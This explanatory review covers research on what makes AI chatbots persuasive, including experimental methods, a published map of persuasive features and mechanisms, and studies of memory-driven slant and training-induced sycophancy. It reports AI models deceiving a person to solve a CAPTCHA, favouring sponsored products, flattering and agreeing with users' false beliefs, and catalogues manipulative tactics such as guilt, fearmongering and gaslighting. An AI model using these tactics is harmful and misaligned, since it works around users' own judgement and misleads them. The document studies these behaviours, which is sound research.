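# Which features of generative AI models make them persuasive, and how those features interact

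## What does it mean for an AI system to persuade someone, and how is it measured?

AI persuasion occurs when an artificial intelligence system shapes people's beliefs or actions. Most current research on it concerns large language models, which generate the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A chatbot may persuade because someone has told it to, as when a campaign uses one to win over voters, or without any such instruction, while giving ordinary advice about a diet, a purchase or a medical worry. Researchers want to know how large the effect is and which properties of the model, such as a friendly manner, a memory of the user or a large supply of facts, produce it. Both questions require a definition of persuasion and a way to measure it.

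### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

The most useful definitions here come from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written largely at Google DeepMind. The paper defines persuasion as influence that shapes someone's beliefs or actions and that they could, at least in theory, resist. This distinguishes it from coercion, which relies on threats and other incentives that nobody can refuse, and from exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances.

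Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. A model's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people to form, reinforce or change a belief, preference or behaviour by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output is also likely to convince people, but it does so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to weaken their own decision-making. Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief. Much manipulation involves no falsehood, as when a chatbot plays on a user's guilt using only true statements.

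El-Sayed and colleagues' definitions include "reinforce", so a model that leaves people surer of what they already thought has persuaded them. The definitions also depend on what an output is likely to do, so a researcher can classify a text without deciding whether the model intended to manipulate anyone. Many philosophical accounts of manipulation require that intention, and it is far from clear what an intention would be in a language model.

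A single conversation often contains both rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. If the client starts exercising, it is hard to tell which part of the conversation caused the change. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They set out to test for manipulation, but they call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" because people may have responded to the honest parts of the conversation as well as the manipulative ones. The classification can also depend on the audience, since a correct argument does not count as rational persuasion for a listener who cannot follow its technical language.

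The distinction separates two kinds of harm, outcome harm and process harm. Suppose a chatbot talks someone into counting calories. If it uses accurate information about diet, there is nothing wrong with the process, but it can still cause outcome harm, because a habit that helps one person reach a healthy weight can endanger someone who was already underweight. If the chatbot shames the user into it, it causes process harm by working around the person's own judgement, even if the user ends up healthier. On this view, manipulation always carries process harm, though other considerations may sometimes outweigh it, and either form of persuasion can lead to outcome harm.

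Harm is hard to measure, and ethics boards would not let researchers deliberately cause much of it, so Akbulut and colleagues use proxies. For process harm, they measure propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative cues. For outcome harm, they measure efficacy, which is how much people change their beliefs or actions after talking with the model. Efficacy is the weaker proxy because a person who changes their mind may well be better off.

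### From a feature of the model to a change in the person

A model feature is a property or behaviour that can be present or absent in an exchange, such as remembering the user or praising them. A mechanism of persuasion is how a feature persuades, such as through trust in the speaker. El-Sayed and colleagues sort several dozen features under six mechanisms and note that one feature can contribute to more than one mechanism.

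A chatbot that remembers that a user is a nurse might explain a proposed tax change through its effect on hospital staffing. She might read this closely when she would have skimmed a general explanation, or she might just warm to a source that seems to understand her work. She ends up agreeing with the proposal more than she did before, but she may or may not sign a petition for it. Behaviour should be measured separately from attitudes, because *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that effects on the two were uncorrelated.

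Experimenters switch a feature on or off and observe whether participants' opinions change. They mostly have to infer what happens in between, often from what participants report about the conversation afterwards. A study can therefore establish quite firmly that a feature changes opinions but leave it unclear how.

### Two routes to a changed mind

Petty and Cacioppo (1986) set out the best-known theory of that middle part in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. They wanted to explain why nearly every factor, even the speaker's expertise, increased persuasion in some studies and reduced it in others. They use "elaboration" to mean careful thought about the information relevant to an issue. They argue that people want to hold correct attitudes but cannot scrutinise every message they meet. How much people elaborate depends on their motivation, such as whether the issue affects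 them, and on their ability, such as whether they know enough and are free of distraction.

When people are motivated and able to think about a message, they tend to take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route and weigh the arguments on their merits. When motivation or ability is low, they tend to take the peripheral route and rely on surface cues, such as an attractive or expert source. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and most real cases fall between them. Attitudes changed by the central route last longer, predict behaviour better and are more resistant to later counterarguments.

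*The Elaboration Likelihood Model* (Petty, 2020) illustrates the difference with an experiment that Petty and Cacioppo published in 1984. Students read arguments for raising tuition fees, either at their own university or at a distant one. Some read three strong arguments, some three weak ones, and some all six. Students whose own fees were at stake judged the quality of the arguments, while the others took more arguments to mean a better case.

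The result is directly relevant to chatbots, which can produce large numbers of arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways in which a large number of factual claims might persuade. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, as the students with nothing at stake did. The study's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

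The model allows the same variable to serve as an argument, act as a cue, or change how much a person thinks and in which direction. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) expect contextualisation, which means framing an explanation in terms of the recipient's job, studies or interests, to play more than one of these roles. It could prompt closer thought by making the subject seem relevant, and it could also make the source seem more trustworthy by making it feel familiar.

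The central and peripheral routes do not correspond to rational persuasion and manipulation. A person can take the central route by thinking carefully about fabricated statistics and still be deceived. Deferring to a real expert relies on a peripheral cue, but it is sensible when a person knows little about the subject.

### The standard experiment

Most recent studies share a basic design. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study of nearly 77,000 UK adults, is a clear example. Each participant received a random political issue, rated their agreement with a position on it from 0 to 100 using three survey items, and wrote a few words of explanation. The treatment group then talked with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a stance fixed in advance. Conversations ran for two to ten turns, with an average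 of seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, participants answered the same items again. A control group answered the questions without a persuasive conversation.

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average opinions at the end. The treatment group's change alone is not enough to measure it, because people asked the same question twice do not always give the same answer, and some will shift just from having thought about the issue. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before the conversation, so if they differ afterwards by more than chance would produce, the conversation caused the difference. Adjusting for the opening ratings makes the estimate more precise.

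Studies use different control groups, so their effects don't all measure the same thing. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the control group a chat about a non-political topic. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs information cards slanted towards one of the options, so their effects measure what the chatbot adds to one-sided reading. Yazan and colleagues had each of their 407 participants talk with one of four versions of a persuasive assistant. Because every participant had a persuasive assistant, the results can be used to compare the versions but not to measure how much any of them persuaded in total.

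### What a five-point effect means

If the control group finishes at an average of 50 and the treatment group at 55, the persuasive effect is five percentage points. Everyone may have moved by five points, or one person in ten may have moved by fifty while the rest did not change, so the effect does not mean that five people in a hundred switched sides.

How many people move from opposition to support depends on where they started. A five-point shift takes someone at 48 past the midpoint, but someone at 20 is still opposed, only slightly less firmly. Some studies therefore report conversions separately. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, found that 48% of initial opponents ended up in support after talking with an AI. When the outcome is yes or no, however, such as signing a petition, a five-point increase means five more signatures for every hundred people.

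The figure also depends on when researchers take the second rating, which is usually within minutes of the conversation. The effect fades with time. In the same study, it fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later. Each estimate also has a margin of error, which papers report as a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data. An estimate of five points is a solid finding if the interval runs from 3 to 7, but if it runs from −1 to 11, the true effect could be zero.

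### How to tell whether two features interact

A chatbot usually has many features, and the effect of two together may not equal the sum of their separate effects. The difference between the combined effect and that sum is called an interaction. To measure it, researchers need a 2×2 factorial design, which randomly assigns people to one of four groups, with a chatbot that has neither feature, only feature A, only feature B, or both. Y00, Y10, Y01 and Y11 are these groups' average final opinions, where the first digit is 1 if the chatbot has feature A and the second is 1 if it has feature B.

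The joint effect of the pair is Y11 − Y00. Taking away the separate effects, Y10 − Y00 and Y01 − Y00, leaves

Interaction = Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00

*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) gives the same formula for patients who receive two treatments. It can also be read as the effect of A when B is present minus the effect of A when B is absent.

The numbers in the table below are invented. Feature A is memory of what the user has said before, and feature B is praise.

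| Invented case | Neither (Y00) | Memory only (Y10) | Praise only (Y01) | Both (Y11) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The features add up | 50 | 54 | 53 | 57 | 0 |
| The features do the same job | 50 | 54 | 53 | 54 | −3 |
| The features strengthen each other | 50 | 54 | 53 | 61 | +4 |

Memory alone adds four points in every row, and praise alone adds three. In the first row, the two together add seven, the sum of their separate effects. In the second row, they add only four, perhaps because both features work by making the user trust the chatbot, and praise adds nothing once memory has secured that trust. In the third row, they add eleven, perhaps because praise is more believable when it refers to something the user really did.

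The chatbot with neither feature still tries to persuade, so Y00 is not the control group from the standard experiment. Suppose people who had no persuasive conversation average 45. The plain chatbot then has an effect of five points, and the four effects in the first row become 5, 9, 8 and 12. The interaction is still zero because the 45 cancels out.

Two features can have a positive interaction even when a chatbot with both is less persuasive than one with neither. For example, if average scores were 50 with neither feature, 46 with either one alone and 49 with both, the interaction would be +7, but the plain chatbot would still be the most persuasive. A negative interaction can arise without any overlap between the features, because people near 100 on the scale have little room left to move.

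Whether two features interact also depends on the scale. Suppose 10% of people sign a petition after talking with the plain chatbot, 20% when it has feature A, 15% when it has feature B, and 25% when it has both. In percentage points, the effects add up exactly, so there is no interaction. In ratios, A doubles the share who sign and B raises it by half, so without an interaction the pair would triple it to 30%, but only 25% sign. Walter and Belo note that the absence of an interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another. For opinions on a 0 to 100 scale, the subtraction formula is the natural choice.

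Detecting an interaction also takes about four times as many participants as detecting an average effect of the same size. Researchers estimate the average effect of A by comparing one half of the participants with the other half. To estimate the interaction, they combine results from four groups, each a quarter of the participants, which doubles the margin of error. Walter and Belo warn that factorial trials often have too few participants to detect interactions, and that most never had this as their main aim. Of 44 medical trials in a review they cite, 82% used the design chiefly to test two treatments in one trial. Yazan and colleagues, who did set out to study an interaction, calculated the smallest one they had an 80% chance of detecting with 407 participants, which works out to roughly 13 points on their scale of 0 to 100.

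## Which features of a model feed which mechanisms of persuasion?

A 2024 paper by El-Sayed and colleagues links 37 features of generative models to six mechanisms of persuasion. Google DeepMind's later experiments on manipulation draw on this mapping. The mapping is a useful starting point, although the evidence for many of its entries is indirect. The first two columns of the table below follow it, and the third condenses the paper's explanations of what happens in the person being persuaded.

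| Mechanism | Model features | Change in the person |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | Politeness; shared interests or similarity; mimicry; praise and flattery; sycophancy and agreeableness; statements about a relationship with the user | The person likes the model and is readier to rely on it |
| Anthropomorphism | References to itself ("I", "me"); a name or role; simulated emotion; tone of voice; human-like appearance\*; gaze\*; facial expression\*; touch\*; gesture\* | The person attributes human traits to the model and feels connected to it |
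| Personalisation | Memory of the user; adaptation to preferences, to views, to psychometric profile and to sentiment; use of personally identifiable information | The message seems relevant, so the person pays attention and remembers it |
| Deception and lack of transparency | Believable answers regardless of context; realistic synthetic content without a label; misrepresented identity; fake expertise or false authority | The person forms a false belief about the subject or the source |
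| Manipulative strategies | Pressure to conform; stirring up negative emotions, for example by fearmongering; gaslighting; alienation or "othering"; scapegoating; threats; unfounded promises | Fear, guilt, self-doubt or the wish to fit in takes the place of reasoning |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Anchoring; defaults; decoys; framing against a reference point; cherry-picking | Mental shortcuts steer the person's choice |

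\* Relevant only to models with a body or an avatar.

### How the features might work

El-Sayed and colleagues define trust as a willingness to depend on someone despite the possibility of bad consequences. Rapport is a sense of close and harmonious connection. Both help a persuader because, as the psychologist Robert Cialdini has observed, people agree more readily to requests from someone they like. Cialdini also argues that people trust others faster when they see them as similar to themselves. A chatbot that claims to share a user's love of hiking might therefore win trust sooner, but El-Sayed and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and leave open how far people can see an AI as sharing their interests. Praise may simply give the user a better opinion of the conversation. Relational statements, such as a claim to have missed the user, encourage people who came for help with a task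 to treat the chatbot as a companion.

A chatbot that writes "I think" can encourage anthropomorphism because the pronoun implies that someone is thinking, and a name or a role such as "tutor" strengthens the impression. Human-like appeals seem to work especially well on people who are looking for social connection. The effect of simulated emotion is less predictable because it can produce different emotions in the user. Guilt tends to make people comply, whereas anger sometimes makes them argue back, so a chatbot that angers a user could weaken its own case.

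A model can deceive people about the source of a message as well as its subject. OpenAI reported in 2023 that a model had posed as a person with impaired vision and got a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. Fake expertise is more common in ordinary use. A model may give false information in a confident, authoritative tone, and a reader who cannot check the content may take the tone as a sign of knowledge. In Petty and Cacioppo's terms, the confidence is then a peripheral cue.

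The manipulative strategies work mainly through emotion and social pressure. A chatbot is not the user's peer, but it can apply a kind of peer pressure by claiming that most people would disapprove of what the user is about to do. Fearmongering exaggerates minor dangers by repeating them, or presents isolated incidents as a trend. Gaslighting is an attempt to make someone doubt their sense of reality. Offering a reward is a borderline case because it deceives the user only if the reward never comes.

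Altering the choice environment changes how the options look. People may judge a medical treatment differently if they hear its survival rate rather than its death rate, though the two figures carry the same information. People also tend to avoid risks when they think about gains and to accept them when they think about losses. A model could therefore nudge an investor towards a risky fund by describing the safe one as locking in a loss. Anchoring leads people to give too much weight to whatever comes first, such as the topics at the top of a model's list when a user asks for the most important political questions.

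A model can cherry-pick without stating anything false. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a model that wrote much less about unsponsored products than about sponsored ones. The company behind the model often sets the defaults, such as the example prompts on a chatbot's opening screen, which suggest what users should ask. Some of the features under this mechanism are therefore part of the product around the model and would not show up in a test of the model alone.

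### Four kinds of adaptation

El-Sayed and colleagues say that personalisation persuades by making a message feel relevant, which increases attention and memory. They cite 1998 research in which computer-tailored nutrition advice had advantages over generic advice. Four of the features they list under this mechanism sound alike but refer to different facts about the user.

Preferences are the options a person favours over others. A model that detects a preference for directness, for example, might adopt a more assertive tone. Views are opinions and beliefs about a subject. An assistant might detect that a user doubts that humans cause climate change, and then show that user less material that contradicts this view. A psychometric profile consists of stable traits that psychologists measure with standardised tests. A model could use one to pick out highly neurotic people and send them frightening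 messages. Sentiment is what the user seems to feel at the moment, which a model can infer from the wording, the course of the dialogue or the sound of a voice. A chatbot that detects impatience might go straight to its main argument.

These differences affect how researchers design experiments. They can collect participants' views or personality scores in a questionnaire before the conversation and include them in the model's instructions. Sentiment changes from one message to the next, so the model has to detect it during the conversation, and it may adapt much more to one participant than to another in the same treatment group. A null result for one kind of tailoring is therefore weak evidence about the others.

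All four kinds depend on memory of the user, because a model cannot adapt to a view it has not retained. El-Sayed and colleagues also list the use of personally identifiable information, such as a name or address, but do not explain how this would persuade anyone.

### Where the map came from

El-Sayed and colleagues compiled the map from a literature review and from workshops with academics in fields such as philosophy, linguistics, neuroscience and economics. They kept only mechanisms that existing research clearly links to persuasion. They ran no experiments, and they don't report their search terms or how many papers they considered, so nobody could repeat the selection.

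Much of the support comes from research that did not study language models. Most of the evidence on manipulative strategies concerns how people influence one another, and most of that on the choice environment comes from psychology and behavioural science. For trust and anthropomorphism, the paper relies heavily on studies of robots, virtual characters and older computer interfaces. The entry on flattery cites *Silicon Sycophants*, a 1997 study by Fogg and Nass of computers that praised their users. The entry on mimicry cites a 2013 study of a virtual agent, and those on touch and gesture cite studies of robots. Some entries have even weaker support: the one on adaptation to views cites work on inferring the structure of social networks, and part of the support for fake expertise is a tweet by the computer scientist Andrew Ng.

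Most entries in the map are only partly supported, which is a bigger problem than their reliance on old or borrowed evidence. For a feature to persuade as the map suggests, models have to display it, it has to trigger the right process in people, and that process has to change what they believe or do. On sycophancy, El-Sayed and colleagues cite research showing that language models side with their users and that larger models do so more, but they cite nothing showing that users find such models more persuasive. The robot studies show that people rate a robot more favourably when it gestures, but not that the gestures change their minds. Antonetti and colleagues did find evidence of persuasion in 2018, when they showed that guilt appeals increase compliance, but their research predates today's chatbots.

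Findings about human persuaders may not carry over to AI. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of experiments, describes a study by Sun and colleagues that compared the two. Human persuaders did better when they told stories, whereas people found AI persuaders more useful when the AI gave information. If that pattern is general, matching features to mechanisms based largely on research into human influence will overrate some features and underrate others. But people can find an AI useful without being persuaded by it, so the study is only a reason for caution.

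### Two meanings of "mechanism"

El-Sayed and colleagues use their central term, "mechanism", in two senses. In an early footnote, they define mechanisms as psychological processes that explain mental and behavioural phenomena, but when they introduce the map, they write that mechanisms "encompass a model's functionalities and attributes" that enable it to persuade. The confusion is clearest with gaslighting, which they list as a feature in the map but call a mechanism when they rank the risks.

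The six headings mix the two senses. Trust and anthropomorphism happen in the user, while personalisation, deception, manipulative strategies and changes to the choice environment are things that a model or its designers do. Each of those four still needs an explanation of what changes in the user. The paper often describes that change, such as the sense of relevance that personalisation produces, but does not separate it from the behaviour that causes it.

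Researchers can confirm that a model personalises its messages by checking its instructions and replies. To show that personalisation persuades by making a message feel relevant, they also have to measure that sense of relevance in readers and show that it changed their opinions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) finds that existing studies almost exclusively report outcomes, such as attitude change or compliance, without measuring the psychological processes that produce them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also describes the understanding of how AI manipulation works as limited.

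*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* examines the step between a model's instructions and a customer's choice by relating eleven persuasive strategies in the model's replies to whether customers chose a sponsored product. Customers were more likely to choose one in conversations with more hedging or personalisation in favour of sponsored products. But the analysis measures strategies in the text, so it does not show what customers were thinking. The use of each strategy was also left to the model, so some conversations may have both prompted a particular strategy and made the customer more willing to buy. The six mechanisms are therefore best read as hypotheses about how features produce their effects.

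### What the map leaves out

El-Sayed and colleagues call their list an incomplete starting point. They limit the paper to text because people persuade one another mainly through language, though they expect parts of the map to extend to voice and images. Yet five of the nine features under anthropomorphism require a body or an avatar, and a sixth, tone of voice, requires speech. Only three apply to an ordinary text chatbot: references to itself, a name or role, and simulated emotion.

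More seriously, later experiments have found large effects from features that the map does not contain. It omits writing speed and information density (the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation). Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI lost its advantage over coached elite debaters when it had to write at human speed and in messages of human length. The map also omits model size and training for persuasion, although Noels and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models were more persuasive and one in which special training made a smaller model as persuasive as a much larger one.

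The paper's purpose probably explains why it omits information density. El-Sayed and colleagues were looking for mechanisms that contribute to harmful persuasion, especially to process harm, and a reply full of accurate and relevant facts causes no such harm. Their map therefore has many entries for guilt, fear and flattery but none for plain argument, which may be what chatbots do best. This omission is a weakness even in a map of harms, because a model that makes many claims may make some false ones.

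Size and training differ from the listed features because developers settle them before any conversation begins, and they can affect many of those features at once. El-Sayed and colleagues note that larger models are more sycophantic, and that training on human ratings can teach a model to project false confidence. Adding "large model" to the table beside "politeness" would be misleading, since a large model may persuade partly by displaying the other features more skilfully.

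Akbulut and colleagues revised part of the map when they turned it into a test. They needed behaviours that a judge could find in a transcript, and after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics they chose eight:

- making the user feel guilty
- frightening the user
- setting an out-group apart and vilifying it
- making users doubt their surroundings
- making users doubt their own perception
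- giving false promises
- pressing the user to conform
- creating false urgency or scarcity

The two kinds of doubt replace the single entry for gaslighting. The 2024 map does not include false urgency or scarcity, as when a seller claims that an offer is about to end. Akbulut and colleagues treat nudging, which changes how choices are arranged, as distinct from manipulation, so their test omits the sixth mechanism. It also omits flattery and sycophancy. Much of the original map would therefore remain untested even if a model scored low on the eight cues.

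### Other ways to classify AI persuasion

Noels and colleagues base their classification on what an experimenter can vary. A database search returned 4,783 peer-reviewed articles and 4,171 preprints, and they screened the 250 that the database ranked as most relevant. They kept only studies that measured a human response, and later extended the survey to October 2025. Their five factors are whether the AI holds a conversation or sends a single message, the size and capability of the model, whether readers know that an AI wrote the text, the design of the prompt, and personalisation. Only personalisation appears under the same name in El-Sayed and colleagues' map.

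This scheme fills several of the gaps. It has a separate heading for model size and puts the use of facts and evidence under prompt design, since researchers usually produce it by instructing the model. It also lists conversation as a feature. El-Sayed and colleagues do not, though they consider it a concern because a model can adjust its approach to each reply and shift someone's views in small steps. A large 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues found a conversation substantially more persuasive than a static message, but Argyle and colleagues and Havin and colleagues found no advantage. The disclosure factor corresponds roughly to misrepresented identity in the map. Noels and colleagues report that people often find a text less persuasive when it has an AI label.

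The five factors are convenient for planning experiments but too coarse to explain the results. Prompt design alone covers tone, persona, storytelling and evidence, so a finding that "the prompt matters" does not show which of them affected persuasion. Warmth and flattery are not separate factors, partly because of what researchers had chosen to test by 2025.

Other researchers classify the language itself. Zeng and colleagues published a scheme in 2024 whose categories include information-based strategies, credibility, emotion, relationships and scarcity. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) uses ChatGPT-4o to apply this scheme to each sentence in dialogues from three persuasion tasks. The mix of strategies varied greatly by task. Information-based strategies made up 10% of the sentences in a donation task but only 2% in MakeMePay. Scarcity appeared in two of the 5,078 sentences in the donation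 task and in 15% of those in a hotel task. These figures measure how often a strategy occurred, not whether it worked. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) applies the same scheme to 6,000 simulated conversations to find out which techniques models use spontaneously in everyday exchanges.

*Persuasion Index* (2026) uses still finer categories. It scores a text on 15 rhetorical dimensions with 55 sub-features, using word lists and simple rules, so a reader can trace every score to particular words or structures. The same text always gets the same score, which makes studies easier to compare. But word lists cannot measure features outside the wording, such as how quickly a reply arrived or whether its examples suit the person reading it.

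Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, use a scheme of nine social dimensions of language that covers both information and social signals: knowledge, power, status, trust, support, similarity, identity, fun and conflict. They took posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and mark the comments that change it. They had three older models, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo, write counterarguments, and used automatic classifiers to compare these with the human comments. Human comments that had changed someone's mind contained knowledge and similarity more often than other human comments. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust, often in an opening such as "I understand your perspective", although trust was among the rarest dimensions in the successful human comments.

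Dönmez and Falenska's classifier uses "trust" to label replies that express trust in the user, whereas El-Sayed and colleagues' map uses it for the user's trust in the model. Expressing trust in users might lead them to trust the model, but Dönmez and Falenska did not test this. Crowdworkers judged the AI-written argument more likely to change the poster's view in 83% of comparisons, but they were guessing how someone else would react, and the AI replies differed from the human comments in many ways. Most human comments contained a single social dimension and about 23% contained none, while every model reply contained at least one and some contained six. Even if a reply did change someone's mind, we could not tell which dimension was responsible.

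## Why do these features overlap?

Replies usually combine several persuasive features, and the 2024 map allows for this. El-Sayed and colleagues note that a model's adaptation to a user's views may not always be clearly separable from its adaptation to the user's sentiment. A feature can also serve more than one mechanism, so they listed each feature only under the mechanism it seemed to fit best.

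Some of the definitions also overlap. Relational statements include simulated empathy and claims to be like the user, although the map has separate entries for simulated emotion and similarity. The example of adaptation to views, an assistant that shows a climate sceptic less contrary material, could equally illustrate cherry-picking.

### Four features in one sentence

Suppose a tenant has complained to a chatbot for months about a broken boiler, and now writes that she is furious and has decided to withhold her rent. The chatbot replies, "After three winters with that boiler, of course you're fed up, and you're right to stop paying, because tenants have won cases like yours." Suppose also that some tenants have won such cases, but landlords have evicted others for withholding rent.

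| Words in the invented reply | Feature | Mechanism in the 2024 map |
|---|---|---|
| "After three winters with that boiler" | Memory of the user | Personalisation |
| "of course you're fed up" | Sympathy, which is both a relational statement and adaptation to sentiment | Trust and rapport; personalisation |
| "you're right to stop paying" | Agreement, which is both sycophancy and adaptation to views | Trust and rapport; personalisation |
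| "because tenants have won cases like yours" | Selective emphasis, or cherry-picking | Alteration of the choice environment |

The parts of the sentence depend on one another. A researcher who deleted the opening words to test the effect of memory would also make the sympathy sound emptier, and would have to change or remove "like yours". Adapting to the tenant's anger is just as hard to separate from adapting to her opinion about the rent, because a reply that soothes her by taking her side does both.

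El-Sayed and colleagues do not explain why the features overlap. Later research suggests four reasons: the features draw on the same knowledge of the user, the same training produces them, they appear in the same words, and users perceive one as another. Nobody has tested this list as a whole, and several reasons can apply to a single reply, so the list is best treated as a way to organize the evidence.

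### The same knowledge of the user

A model with access to a user's past conversations can use them to choose a familiar example, guess the user's opinions and decide which facts to put first. Switching on memory therefore makes several features possible at once.

Researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy looked for such effects in people's own ChatGPT accounts just before the US midterm elections of November 2026. They recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races and reported the study on the CITP Blog. Each account received the same election questions twice with memory on and twice with memory off. The repeats let the researchers measure how much ChatGPT's answers vary when the setting stays the same. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the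 Republican side) without being told which answers had used memory.

Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers in the same setting did, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' seven-point scale. Memory also moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, a small shift compared with the ordinary variation between answers. An answer with memory was at least a point closer to that party than the matching answer without memory 19% of the time, and at least a point further away 14% of the time.

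The tilt was also hard to see. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Memory did not change its tone towards the candidates or the political leaning of the sites it cited, so the researchers conclude that the difference seems to lie in what the answers emphasise. For example, ChatGPT named the Republican candidate first in 56% of its answers to Democratic users with memory off, and in 48% with memory on. Turning memory on had therefore changed the selection and order of information, which El-Sayed and colleagues list under a different mechanism from memory.

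The comparison may understate how much knowledge of a user's politics matters. Even with memory off, a chatbot often has access to the user's full name and rough location. According to ChatGPT's own reports, only 41% of the participants had talked with it about politics, elections or government, so it may have had little relevant information about many of them.

*After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports the Princeton team's repeat of the audit with 167 users about a week after the vote. Answers with and without memory differed by 0.16 standard deviations. The pull towards the user's own party fell to 0.08, which chance could more easily explain (p = .07). Open recommendations rose to 34 of 616 answers, 17 with memory on and 17 with it off, so memory does not affect everything a model does. Both sets of results are preliminary,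 and the researchers measured only the model's answers, not whether anyone changed their mind.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested the role of knowledge about the user more directly. They collected two weeks of real chats from 38 people, an average of 90 queries each, and had models answer new questions with and without that history. Participants rated how closely the models' explanations of political topics reflected their own views. The history made explanations reflect those views more closely only when the model could infer the person's politics from it. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of participants, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%.

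Knowledge of the user explains less about the models' personal advice. A short memory profile increased overly agreeable advice by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, with no significant change in GPT 5.1. But Llama 4 Scout also became 15% more agreeable after a synthetic conversation that had nothing to do with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 14 models. It measured inappropriate agreement, defined as endorsing a claim when the context calls for correction or resistance. Placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with a different persona also raised it, while a long impersonal text lowered it slightly. Some of the extra agreement therefore seems to come from the presence of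 personal conversation, even when it involves someone else.

### A shared cause in training

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers and choose the one they prefer. A separate model learns to predict these choices and gives each answer a score, called a reward. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree.

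Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief and answers that either endorse the belief or do not. In an idealised version of the training, the share of endorsing answers changes by

Change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of the original model's answers that endorse the belief. Training gives each answer a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. The average weight is m₁ for endorsing answers, m₀ for the others and Z for all answers together. Suppose p is 30%, m₁ is 2 and m₀ is 1. Then Z is 1.3, and training raises the share of endorsing answers by about 16 points, to 46%. If the original model never endorses the belief, p is zero and training cannot increase the share. Because the weights grow exponentially, a few endorsing answers with very high rewards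 can increase sycophancy even when corrections receive higher rewards on average.

The theorem behind this formula applies to any behaviour that researchers can score in an answer. If raters also like praise, a friendly tone and confidence, the same training will increase all of these, and researchers will later find them together in the finished model.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked three large collections of human preferences and found that raters had only a weak tendency to prefer agreement. In the collection with the largest gap, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In the collection with the smallest gap, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user's claim was correct. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims,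 raters on the open platform Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, whereas raters recruited across five countries for a dataset on diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Training on human approval can therefore make models sycophantic, but how much depends on who the raters are and what they are rating.

Training for one feature can also produce another without any human ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, which GPT-4o had rewritten in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. On questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, the warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.43 percentage points on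 average. The gap grew to 11 points when users also stated a false belief and to 11.9 when they expressed sadness, but shrank to 5.24 when they expressed admiration or deference towards the model.

Several checks support the conclusion that warmth was responsible. Any further training might have damaged the models, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style: direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models performed about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points. Instructing models to be warm, without further training, had similar but weaker and less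 consistent effects.

"Warmth" in this experiment combined expressions of empathy, pronouns such as "we", informal language and validating language. Validating users is close to agreeing with them, so the training may have taught the models sycophancy fairly directly, even though the rewritten replies kept the original facts. A narrower kind of friendliness might reduce accuracy less.

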